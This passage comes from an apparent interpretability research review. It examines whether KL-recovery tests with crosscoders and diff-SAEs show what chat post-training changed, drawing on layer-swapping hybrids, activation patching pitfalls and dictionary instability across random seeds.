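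Self-correction fits the timing account better. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 250 competition problems from two versions of Qwen3-4B, and compared responses to the same problem. Responses with self-correction were more accurate than those without it, by 27 percentage points in the reasoning version and 8 in the instruction-tuned version. The reasoning version may be better at noticing when a step needs correcting, which would support Venhoff and colleagues' reading, or at making the correction, which would not.

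## Whether chat-model layers work on base-model activations

The baseline for KL recovery uses a hybrid that feeds the base model's activations into the chat model's later layers. Post-training adjusted those layers to the chat model's own activations, so the hybrid's predictions can go wrong for two reasons. The base activation may lack a feature that the later layers use, or it may represent the feature in a form they can't use.

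The output alone doesn't distinguish a base model that lacks information from one that stores it in a form the later chat layers don't use. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and a later chat layer raises the logit of "cannot" by three times the first number. After a harmful request, the chat model's early layers produce (1, 0). A base model that does not detect the harm produces (0, 0), and one that detects it but stores it in the second number produces (0, 1). The chat layer adds 3 to the logit for the chat activation and nothing for either base activation. Patching in the chat model's first number corrects the prediction in both cases, although the information was missing only in the first.

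### Early evidence of compatibility

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching to find out why training on arithmetic made a model better at a different task. In this task, the model reads a list of what seven boxes contain and must say what is in one of them. Llama 7B answered 66% of the prompts correctly, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic each answered 82% correctly. The researchers identified the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that do this task, and replaced their outputs in Llama 7B with outputs from the fine-tuned models on the same prompt.

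Replacing the heads that fetch the answer raised Llama 7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Replacing the heads that pass on the answer's position also helped considerably. The second result is better evidence of compatibility because a better position signal helps only if the base model's own fetching heads can use it, whereas the fetching heads act directly on the output. Prakash and colleagues note that the fine-tuned models could have encoded this information in quite different directions or at different scales. However, their experiment covers one task, and it puts fine-tuned activations into a base model, which is the reverse of the KL baseline.

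*Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, reports evidence in the other direction. Replacing the chat model's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on the base model did little harm to its predictions, only slightly more than using one trained on the chat model. The chat model's later layers can therefore work with activations built from directions learned on the base model. But the autoencoder computed the strength of each direction from the chat model's activations, so the result doesn't show that the base model would have activated the right directions.

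Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, swapped blocks of layers between base models and their supervised fine-tuned versions. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, swapping a fifth of the layers changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by at most 0.3 percentage points in the examples they give. The layers evidently work together well enough to answer exam questions, but a base model can already answer many of those, so the test gives little evidence about behaviour that chat training added.

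### The four-cell test

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured directly how much the later layers depend on the earlier ones. Zhou calls any model trained further from a base model its descendant, since some of the models tested are not chat models. The test has four steps:

1. Give both models the same plain prompt, without a chat template, and let each write its most probable token at every position.
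2. Stop at the first position where they disagree. Call the base model's token t⁻ and the descendant's token t⁺.
3. Split both models at the same layer, about 60% of the way up, and run all four combinations of early and late layers on the text so far.
4. For each combination, compute the logit margin, logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻).

A higher margin means that the combination favours the descendant's token more strongly. Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's has one effect on base activations and another on the descendant's activations:

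- Δ(base) = margin(base early, descendant late) − margin(base early, base late)
- Δ(descendant) = margin(descendant early, descendant late) − margin(descendant early, base late)
- interaction: C = Δ(descendant) − Δ(base)

If C is near zero, the descendant's late layers have the same effect on either model's activations. If C is positive, they have a larger effect on activations from the descendant's own early layers. All four combinations use the descendant's output matrix, so a change in that matrix can't produce the difference.

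Zhou ran the test on five pairs of base and chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 prompts about conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the chat model's late layers raised the margin by 0.759 after base early layers and by 2.439 after chat early layers, so

C = 2.439 − 0.759 = 1.680

The chat model's late layers multiplied the odds of the chat token against the base token by about 2 when they worked on base activations and by about 11 when they worked on chat activations. Measured in log odds, they kept about 31% of their usual effect on base activations. The interaction between the late layers and the activations they received was positive in every model pair, from 1.25 for Llama 3.1 8B to 2.53 for Mistral 7B.

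At these positions, switching to the chat model's late layers changed the top token about as often on base activations as on chat activations, but more than half of the changes on base activations led to a token other than the chat model's top token. On base activations, the switch changed the top token at 48.6% of positions and made it match the chat model's at only 22.3%. On chat activations, the figures were 52.9% and 51.3%.

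The interaction is the same if one replaces the early layers instead. Rearranging the four margins gives

C = (effect of chat early layers before chat late layers) − (effect of chat early layers before base late layers)

A positive C can therefore mean that the chat model's late layers need input from its early layers, or that its early layers supply something only its late layers can use. The test measures how much the two halves depend on each other, but it doesn't show which half had to adapt.

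### Seven descendants of one base model

The strength of this dependence varies widely even among models trained from the same base. Zhou tested seven descendants of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,400 prompts, splitting them all at layer 19 of 32:

| Descendant | Interaction C |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 (fine-tuned on mathematics) | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| R1-Distill (trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning) | +1.39 |
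| Meta's official chat version | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.73 |
| Tulu Final, after reinforcement learning | +2.20 |

A large change in the late layers doesn't necessarily need more help from the early ones. On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raised the margin by 3.43 after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 after OpenMath2's own. This effect is larger than the average in the five chat models, but it didn't depend on OpenMath2's early layers. The base model's activations evidently contained what the late layers needed to favour the new mathematical token.

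The values in the table are not fully comparable, because each descendant first disagrees with the base model at different positions and over different tokens. A model with more extreme logits would also have a larger C, even if its late layers kept the same share of their effect on base activations. OpenMath2's result on mathematics avoids the second problem, because the ratio of its two effects is about 1 regardless of the scale of its logits.

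Zhou also continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on either code or biomedical text. Each model got nearly 5% better at predicting text in its own field, but their interactions on the general prompts were −0.002 and +0.018. The biomedical model's interaction rose to +0.283 on biomedical prompts. The results on general prompts suggest that further training doesn't automatically make the halves depend on each other. However, these were small training runs, and the interaction would also have been small if the late layers had changed little.

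A similar contrast appears when researchers divide the computation by token position instead of by layer. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned chat models on narrow tasks, then had them generate answers using the original chat model's keys and values for the prompt. Keys and values are the stored vectors through which attention reads earlier tokens. The fine-tuned models mostly lost trained habits, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, but mostly kept trained skills, such as converting Hungarian spelling to pronunciation. Habits seem to depend more than skills on how the model has processed the prompt, which would fit the difference between OpenMath2 and the general chat models.

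### The same answers from different instructions

The seven descendants differ in their data, training methods and amount of training, so the comparison can't show why their interactions differ. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models to give identical answers and changed only how the prompt requested them. Each problem had four answer formats: plain text, two structured-data formats (JSON and XML), and the answer spelled backwards. One model in each pair learned from ordinary instructions, and the other from invented codes such as "::DAX::", each of which always stood for the same format.

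The two training sets each had 1,928 examples, with the same problems and target answers. Zhou trained three pairs from Qwen3 4B and three from Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the interaction at the first token of the answer on 468 test cases. Every model followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

| Base model | Training run | C, ordinary instructions | C, invented codes | Difference |
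|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1 | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.1 |
| | 2 | +0.4 | +9.9 | +9.5 |
| | 3 | +1.6 | +5.7 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | −4.5 | −2.5 | +2.1 |
| | 2 | −6.2 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| | 3 | −3.8 | +2.9 | +6.7 |

The invented codes increased the interaction in all six pairs, by an average of 5.56 for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. Models can therefore learn the same answers but divide the computation between their layers quite differently.

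Zhou tentatively attributes this to routing. The base model can already process a request for JSON, so its early layers produce an activation that trained late layers can use. The code "::DAX::" is new to the base model, so the trained early layers first have to connect it with a format. The late layers could instead have learned to interpret the code directly through attention. In this experiment, they probably depend on the trained early layers because the base model has no information about what the code means. A positive interaction therefore doesn't prove that late layers process base activations incorrectly.

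The absolute values are harder to explain. Llama's interaction was strongly negative with ordinary instructions, so the trained late layers had a larger effect on base activations than on their own model's. Perhaps the trained early layers had already made the right token likely, leaving the late layers less to add. The size of the Qwen result depends on the token used for comparison. Using the target token's logit alone lowers Qwen's average difference from 5.56 to 2.15 (95% interval 0.06 to 5.05) but barely changes Llama's.

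### Checks on the interaction

A rotation between the two models' activations could make the models look more dependent than they are. In the two-number example, the second base model had the right information in the wrong place, and rotating its activation would have fixed the prediction. Zhou fitted a rotation between each pair's activations on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. The average interaction was 1.609 without the rotation and 1.615 with it, so a general misalignment of the two models' directions doesn't explain the result. The directions could still differ in ways that vary with the context, which a fixed rotation can't correct.

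The result also doesn't depend on splitting the models at one particular layer. The average interaction was 1.67 with the split at 40% of the depth, 1.80 at 50%, 1.15 at 80%, and 0.34 when Zhou replaced only the final layer. The interaction was positive for all five pairs at every split.

The choice of token matters more. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large as at the first one. When Zhou scored the same two tokens at an earlier position, before the models disagreed, the interaction was 3% as large. The 1.680 figure therefore applies to positions where the models are about to choose different words. An average over a whole response would include many positions where they agree, so it would probably be much smaller.

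Zhou limits the conclusion to these local choices and doesn't treat the hybrids as models that could write complete answers. But a local choice can affect the rest of an answer. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, Zhou forced one token where the two models disagreed and let Meta's chat model finish the solution. The chat model got 74.9% right when the forced token was its own and 71.7% when it was the base model's.

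### Hybrids that write or judge text

Dumas and colleagues did generate text with hybrids. They replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model one after another with the chat model's layers, and this experiment produced the hybrid that named ChatGPT and OpenAI. With half of the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions but kept the base model's blunt style. It identified itself as Google's Gemma only once the replacement reached layers 20 to 25 of 26.

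They suggest that the chat layers represent the speaker as a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turn this representation into "ChatGPT". If so, the base model's late layers can use a chat feature but produce the wrong answer from it. The evidence comes from a single question, though, and the base model might have given the same answer to a prompt that simply presented it as an assistant. The half-converted model also seems to have its chat layers first and its base layers second, the opposite order from the KL baseline.

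Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, replaced only the MLPs in either the early or late layers of the Gemma 3 4B chat model with those from the base model, then had it write responses of up to 512 tokens. Replacing the late MLPs lowered its score for assistant-like style from 4.73 to 3.93, but the score was 4.75 when the early MLPs were replaced. The model can therefore keep its chat style without some of the early chat processing, though the early attention layers still came from the chat model. Zhou chose Gemma because the late MLPs had the largest effect there, and warns against treating them as a self-contained module for following instructions.

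In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) built the hybrids closest to the KL baseline by joining the early layers of base models to the late layers of their supervised fine-tuned versions. The task was to judge whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. The scores below measure how well the models separated true statements from false ones, with 0 for guessing and negative values for ranking false statements above true ones. Both models have 32 layers.

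| Layers | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base throughout | 0.63 | −0.87 |
| 8 base layers, then fine-tuned | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| 16 base layers, then fine-tuned | 0.38 | −0.94 |
| Fine-tuned throughout | 3.20 | 4.15 |

With 8 base layers, the hybrids judged the statements at least as well as the fine-tuned models, but with 16 they did no better than the base models, even though their entire upper half was fine-tuned. For this task, the fine-tuned late layers depended on something that fine-tuning had added in layers 9 to 16. An experiment with only one split depth could have found either complete compatibility or complete dependence.

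A hybrid can also behave unlike either of the models it combines. Laubrock asked the models whether German textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI. The Apertus base model scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04, but a hybrid with 8 fine-tuned layers followed by base layers scored −0.50. On ordinary factual statements the hybrids stayed close to the original models, so joining the layers doesn't disturb every judgement. Laubrock cautions that the comparison is uneven because scores near zero are easier to disturb than the clearly positive scores on factual statements.

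### Consequences for the KL baseline

Zhou found that late chat layers keep part of their effect on base activations, which is consistent with the drop in KL that Minder and colleagues got by switching to those layers. The remaining KL can come from missing information, information in the wrong form, or disturbances that occur only in the hybrid. A latent can raise KL recovery by repairing any of these, so high recovery alone doesn't show that the latent represents a concept introduced by chat training.

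The second form of Zhou's equation shows that, in the five chat models, changing the early layers raised the margin by 1.680 more when the late layers came from the chat model than when they came from the base model. If the same holds for chat latents in Gemma 2 2B, the recovery figures from the patching test will overstate how well the latents would work if researchers added them to the base model and let it finish the computation.

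Researchers could measure this dependence in Gemma 2 2B by running the one combination that the patching test leaves out, with chat layers up to layer 13 and base layers after it. The full base model had a KL of 0.482 from the chat model. A KL of 0.1 for the hybrid would mean that the base model's later layers can already use most of what the early chat layers provide, while a KL of 0.4 would mean that they lack much of what turns chat features into chat predictions.

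Zhou's rotation check would also be useful here. A rotation changes the form of an activation without adding information about the request. If rotating the base activations lowered the baseline KL from 0.282 to 0.200, that would count as a 29% recovery without any chat latents. Zhou's results suggest that the drop would be small, but Gemma 2 2B was not among the five pairs, and those prompts had no chat template. The mismatch could be larger in the patching test than in Zhou's because the base model is unfamiliar with template tokens.

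## What a fall in KL does and does not prove

When Dumas and colleagues added their diff-SAE's whole reconstruction to the base model's activations, the KL from the chat model fell by 88%. It is tempting to conclude that the dictionary holds 88% of what post-training changed, and in general that latents which remove x% of the KL are x% of the change. That conclusion needs all of these to be true:

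- the baseline KL covers everything post-training changed
- the effects of different latents add up
- the patched model reaches its predictions the way the chat model does
- the latents are the real units of the change
- a model with a low KL from the chat model behaves like the chat model
- latents that can produce the chat model's predictions are the ones it relies on

The claim about the baseline is false because the hybrid in these tests already has the chat model's later layers. At best, x% is a share of what the middle-layer activations contribute on the text the researchers chose. Even this narrower claim depends on the other assumptions.

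### Recoveries that add up to more than 100%

A dictionary's reconstruction and its error add up to the whole difference between the two models' activations, but the shares of the KL gap that they close separately add up to more than 100%. The total is 120% for the crosscoder (60% each) and 118% for the diff-SAE (88% and 30%).

An example with a vocabulary of two tokens, "To" and "I", shows how this happens. Suppose the base model gives them equal logits, the chat model gives "To" a logit 4 higher than "I", and two latents each contribute 2 of those 4.

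| Added to the base model | Lead of "To" | Probability of "To" | KL(patched ‖ chat) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 1.33 | 0% |
| Either latent | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 90% |
| Both latents | 4 | 98% | 0 | 100% |

Each latent closes 90% of the KL gap on its own, but only 10% when the other has already been added. The first change in the right direction removes most of the KL, whichever latent produces it.

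For small differences, KL behaves like a squared distance, which gives a general rule. Let a and b be the effects of the two parts on the prediction, scaled so that the baseline KL is ‖a + b‖². After the researcher adds the first part, ‖b‖² remains, so the two recoveries total

(1 − ‖b‖² / ‖a + b‖²) + (1 − ‖a‖² / ‖a + b‖²) = 1 + 2 a·b / ‖a + b‖²

A total above 100% means the two parts push the prediction in partly the same direction. By this formula, their effects have a cosine similarity of about 0.25 for the crosscoder and 0.31 for the diff-SAE. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder's error contains as much behaviourally relevant information as its reconstruction. The low similarity suggests that the error and the reconstruction contain mostly different information. But the approximation is rough, because base and chat predictions are far apart at the positions that matter most.

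Recoveries can also total less than 100%. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the strengths of two latents. Both are 1 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The neuron switches on only if both latents are added, so each would recover nothing by itself, and a researcher who ranked latents one at a time would discard both. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that earlier work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that patching estimates contain such interaction effects, and that the effects grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

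Averaging over the order in which the parts are added makes their shares total 100%. The crosscoder's reconstruction recovers 60% if added first and the remaining 40% if added after the error, an average of 50%. The diff-SAE's reconstruction recovers 88% and 70% in the two orders, an average of 79%, which leaves 21% for its error. With many latents, one averages over many orders. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but the result depends on how the dictionary divides the change. If the dictionary split one latent into two identical halves, each would get half the credit.

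### Activations that neither model produces

Adding all of a crosscoder's latents combines the chat model's reconstruction with the base model's error. Adding only some of them sets those features to their chat values and leaves the rest at their base values. Such combinations may never occur in either model on real text, so the later layers may respond to them in ways they normally wouldn't.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that mixing parts of natural activations will eventually produce unnatural ones in almost any geometry. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper also measures three common interventions in real models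 and finds that all of them move activations away from the natural distribution. One of these interventions replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, which is close to what the recovery tests do.

Some of this displacement is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the product. Grant and colleagues worry about activations that switch on a pathway ordinary inputs never use but still give the expected answer.

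Makelov and colleagues constructed a case of this kind. In a simplified version, each activation has two numbers. The first varies with the input, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on natural text, but later layers would respond strongly if it changed. A researcher who patches along the diagonal from an input with activation (1, 0) into one with (0, 0) gets (0.5, 0.5). The output changes, so the diagonal seems to carry the information the model uses, but the effect comes entirely from the second number, which stays at 0 on natural text. Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. Zhou cites Makelov and colleagues, along with Heimersheim and Nanda's guide to activation patching, to warn that unnatural activations, badly chosen metrics or dormant pathways can make patching results misleading.

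Liu and Chen tested whether researchers can detect the problem. They planted extra pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit has a threshold slightly above the highest value that any test prompt produces, so it stays inactive until an intervention pushes the model past that threshold. The interventions were meant to change a verb from singular to plural, or a pronoun from "he" to "she". Liu and Chen repeated each successful intervention with the planted units switched off to identify the successes that depended on them.

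Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect false successes. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A better test was to confine every later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same output, then measure how much of the effect disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

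When no pathways had been planted, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in the GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on out-of-range neurons. The figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, for which Liu and Chen had deliberately excluded the directions that normally carry the answer. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring about out-of-range values, the visible form of the problem, but are little evidence about unnatural combinations of normal values.

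The risk also depends on how researchers find their directions. When Liu and Chen trained a direction to change the output of a model with visible planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. Crosscoders and diff-SAEs learn to rebuild natural activations without reference to the output, so their training doesn't reward using such pathways. The risk is higher for the steering vectors that Venhoff and colleagues trained directly on next-token predictions, and for the latents that Aranguri and colleagues selected for their effect on KL. Large steering strengths add to the risk, and Grant and colleagues mention published experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

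The recovery test has another advantage over Liu and Chen's tasks, which measure only which of two words the model rates as more likely. For a high recovery, the patched model must match whole probability distributions over hundreds of conversations, which would be hard to do by accident. Liu and Chen's test would still be worth adding. Researchers could confine the chat model's later neurons to their ranges on normal chat text and compute the KL again. If the recovery remained high, that would be good evidence that the latents work through ordinary processing.

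### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

If latents are the units of what post-training changed, retraining the dictionary should produce the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

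Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than those with TopK, even at the same sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents per input. Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders with BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK, to avoid false chat-only latents. This may also have made the individual latents less reproducible.

Some of the instability comes from the training method rather than the language model. *Aligned Training* (2026) identifies two sources: the encoder and decoder learn separately, and a latent's scale can shift between them without affecting the reconstruction. A modified training method made dictionaries considerably more consistent on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, next to the layer in the recovery tests. The paper attributes the apparent stability of another proposed remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, to starting every run from shared initial weights.

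Two dictionaries can also disagree about latents while agreeing about the space those latents cover. Suppose the difference between chat and base activations is (2, 0), and KL is proportional to squared distance:

| Dictionary | Latent directions | Recovery from each latent alone | Recovery from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 100% and 0% | 100% |
| Seed 2 | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 50% and 50% | 100% |

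For the same change, a researcher would report that a single latent explains the whole gap if they used the first dictionary, and that two latents are equally important if they used the second.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something like this in practice. They estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in an independently trained dictionary. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but they reflected low-dimensional structure that dictionaries trained from different seeds divided differently.

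This answers part of the objection well. If most of the predictive signal is in stable features, the recovery from a whole dictionary should change little between seeds. The recovery from a selected set is less stable, and so is any count of the features chat training added. Selection depends on a score for each latent, and if a different seed splits a concept into different latents, those latents will get different scores.

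Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well overall. So a vector that steers a behaviour successfully isn't necessarily the model's own representation of that behaviour.

Smaller dictionaries may be more reproducible. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the much better agreement between their 15-latent dictionaries partly to size. They note that Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller models and dictionaries. It would be worth retraining the 2,304-latent diff-SAE with different seeds. If its most chat-specific latents recovered about 37% of the KL every time, that figure would reflect the models rather than one particular dictionary.

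Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary can be incomplete. No latent represents the changes left in its reconstruction error, so a list of latents would omit those changes even if researchers understood every latent.

### Similar predictions and different responses

Recovery tests use teacher forcing, so a patched model that gives a bad token too much probability still predicts the next token from the chat model's text, whereas a model that writes its own response has to continue from its mistakes.

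A low KL per token doesn't guarantee the same text, because small differences add up quickly over a response. If the patched model chose a different token from the chat model 2% of the time, the probability of writing the same 200 tokens would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or under 2%. Most of these differences would be harmless changes of wording, though, so the two models can write different text and still behave the same way, for example by giving the same advice.

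A few tokens do matter, however. Forcing a single base-model token into a mathematics solution lowered the accuracy of Meta's chat model by about three percentage points in Zhou's experiment, and it also lowered Tulu Final's accuracy from 80.9% to 78.4%. The chat models wrote the rest of each solution, so these figures include any recovery from the bad token. A patched model could go wrong at more than one token, and it would have to recover using its own imperfect predictions.

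Zhou also measured how the mismatch between early and late layers develops over several tokens. Each combination of layers scored two short continuations, one from the base model and one from its descendant. On the same set of cases, the interaction was 1.17 at the first disagreement and 2.71 when the score included eight more tokens, so the later tokens added to the mismatch. Zhou notes that this describes fixed continuations, not text that the hybrids would write freely.

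Studies that measured both predictions and behaviour give mixed results. Felicio's two compressed models had the same KL but very different accuracy in mathematics. Chen and colleagues' new output layer nearly closed the gap over the first ten tokens, which was enough for safety but not for mathematics. Refusals depend heavily on how a response begins, but a calculation can fail at any step. How well KL recovery predicts behaviour probably depends on which part of the response determines the behaviour.

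Accuracy alone measures how many problems a hybrid solves, not whether it solves the same ones as the reasoning model or solves them in the same way. On one set of competition problems, Venhoff and colleagues' smallest hybrid recovered 107% of the accuracy gap, because it scored 39.2% and the reasoning model 38.5%. KL recovery can't exceed 100%, because KL divergence from the chat model can't fall below zero.

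Averages can also hide cases that an intervention makes worse. Suppose all conversations start with the same KL, and adding some latents removes 90% of it in four out of five conversations but increases it by 60% in the fifth. The average recovery is 60%. Braun similarly reports that many steering vectors work on average but have little effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. They were more reliable when the differences between the example activations used to compute them pointed in similar directions. Braun's explanation is that a single direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour. Reporting the spread of recoveries across conversations would therefore help reveal these cases, especially for rare behaviour, which hardly affects the mean.

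Researchers could test free generation with existing tools. At each step, both models would process the text so far, the dictionary would compute its strengths, and the patched model would generate the next token. Because the text would come from the patched model, Minder and colleagues' KL(patched ‖ chat), summed over the tokens in each response and averaged across responses, would give the true divergence between whole responses. Judges could then compare the answers with the chat model's answers to the same prompts.

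### Adding latents and removing them

A recovery test adds latents to base activations and measures whether they are enough to bring the prediction closer to the chat model's. It doesn't show that the chat model needs those latents. To test that, a researcher would remove them from the chat model's activations and measure how far its predictions move.

For a whole dictionary, the published results already contain this test. Subtracting the crosscoder's reconstructed difference from the chat activation gives

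h(chat) − ( ĥ(chat) − ĥ(base) ) = ĥ(base) + ε(chat)

This is the activation that Minder and colleagues used to measure the recovery from the error. An error recovery of 60% leaves 40% of the baseline KL, so removing the crosscoder's whole reconstruction from the chat model creates a KL equal to 40% of the baseline. The same calculation works for the other results:

| Dictionary and tokens | KL removed by adding the reconstruction to the base activation | KL created by removing it from the chat activation |
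|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, full response | 60% | 40% |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, tokens 2 to 10 | 78% | 55% |
| L1 crosscoder, tokens 2 to 10 | 78% | 48% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 70% |

In every case, removing the reconstruction has a smaller effect than adding it. The diff-SAE does best on both tests, which makes its result more convincing than the 88% alone would. The crosscoder's 40% shows that its error can keep the chat model's predictions fairly close to normal without any of the reconstructed changes. The earlier averages over order, 50% and 79%, are the midpoints of the results from these two tests.

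Overlapping effects could explain the gap between the results of adding and removing latents. If two latents can each start a refusal, adding either one may be enough, while removing only one may do nothing because the other still works. Later layers can also compensate for a missing signal, which Liu and Chen list as a complication for tests of this kind, called self-repair. A small effect from removal is therefore weak evidence that a latent is unimportant. In this simple case, removing both latents together would show whether they matter.

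The published figures don't show what happens when the selected latents are removed from the chat model. On the early tokens, the more chat-specific half of Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK selection recovered 50% of the KL. If removing those 1,588 latents from the chat model created a similar amount of KL, the chat model would evidently depend on them. If it created only 5%, the latents would be one of several ways to produce the same predictions. The same recovery figure is therefore compatible with two quite different descriptions of what post-training did.

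Research on refusal shows why both tests are useful. The refusal direction passed both in chat models, but in the base model LLaMA 1 it passed only the first. So a direction can be sufficient to produce a behaviour that the model normally produces another way.

Venhoff and colleagues used two of the pairs trained with reinforcement learning to test which parts of their reasoning hybrid were necessary. These controls are better evidence about reinforcement learning than their earlier ones, which used QwQ-32B. The table shows the share of the accuracy gap that each version recovered, averaged over school and competition mathematics.

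| Version of the hybrid | 1.5B and 32B models |
|---|---|
| Complete | about 77% for both |
| Category chosen at random | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Steering at random positions | −8% and 28% |

The random vectors made the models worse than no steering, so it is not enough to steer in an arbitrary direction at the positions where the two models disagree. The choice of category also matters much more than it did in the QwQ-32B experiment. But these controls remove parts of the hybrid, so they show what the hybrid depends on. To find out what the reasoning model depends on, one would have to suppress the corresponding directions in its activations and check whether its reasoning fails at the same steps.

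### How far the results have been repeated

Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected the richest representations there. That is sensible for finding features, but it doesn't show how recovery changes with depth. At an early layer, the baseline KL should usually be small because the two models have had few layers in which to diverge. Near the last layer, it should approach the full gap between their predictions. The same percentage recovered could therefore represent very different amounts of KL at different layers, so a comparison across layers would also need to give the amounts in nats.

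Their confidence intervals became much narrower when they repeated the L1 test on more text, so the intervals mainly reflect variation between conversations. They don't show how much the result would change if the crosscoder were trained from a different seed. Dumas and colleagues obtained nearly the same full-response recovery for the crosscoder, but the two teams share members and used the same pair of models. Aranguri and colleagues separately trained a diff-SAE on the same layer of the same model. They examined individual latents and tokens, so their work supports the method more than the percentage.

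The finding of false chat-only latents has been replicated more independently. Minder and colleagues found the same problems in their own crosscoders for Llama models and in one trained by Kissane and colleagues, which supports the criticism of the L1 penalty across different training runs and model families. The 60% and 88% recoveries still need a comparable test, ideally on a larger model from another family, with several seeds, and with the selected latents both added and removed.
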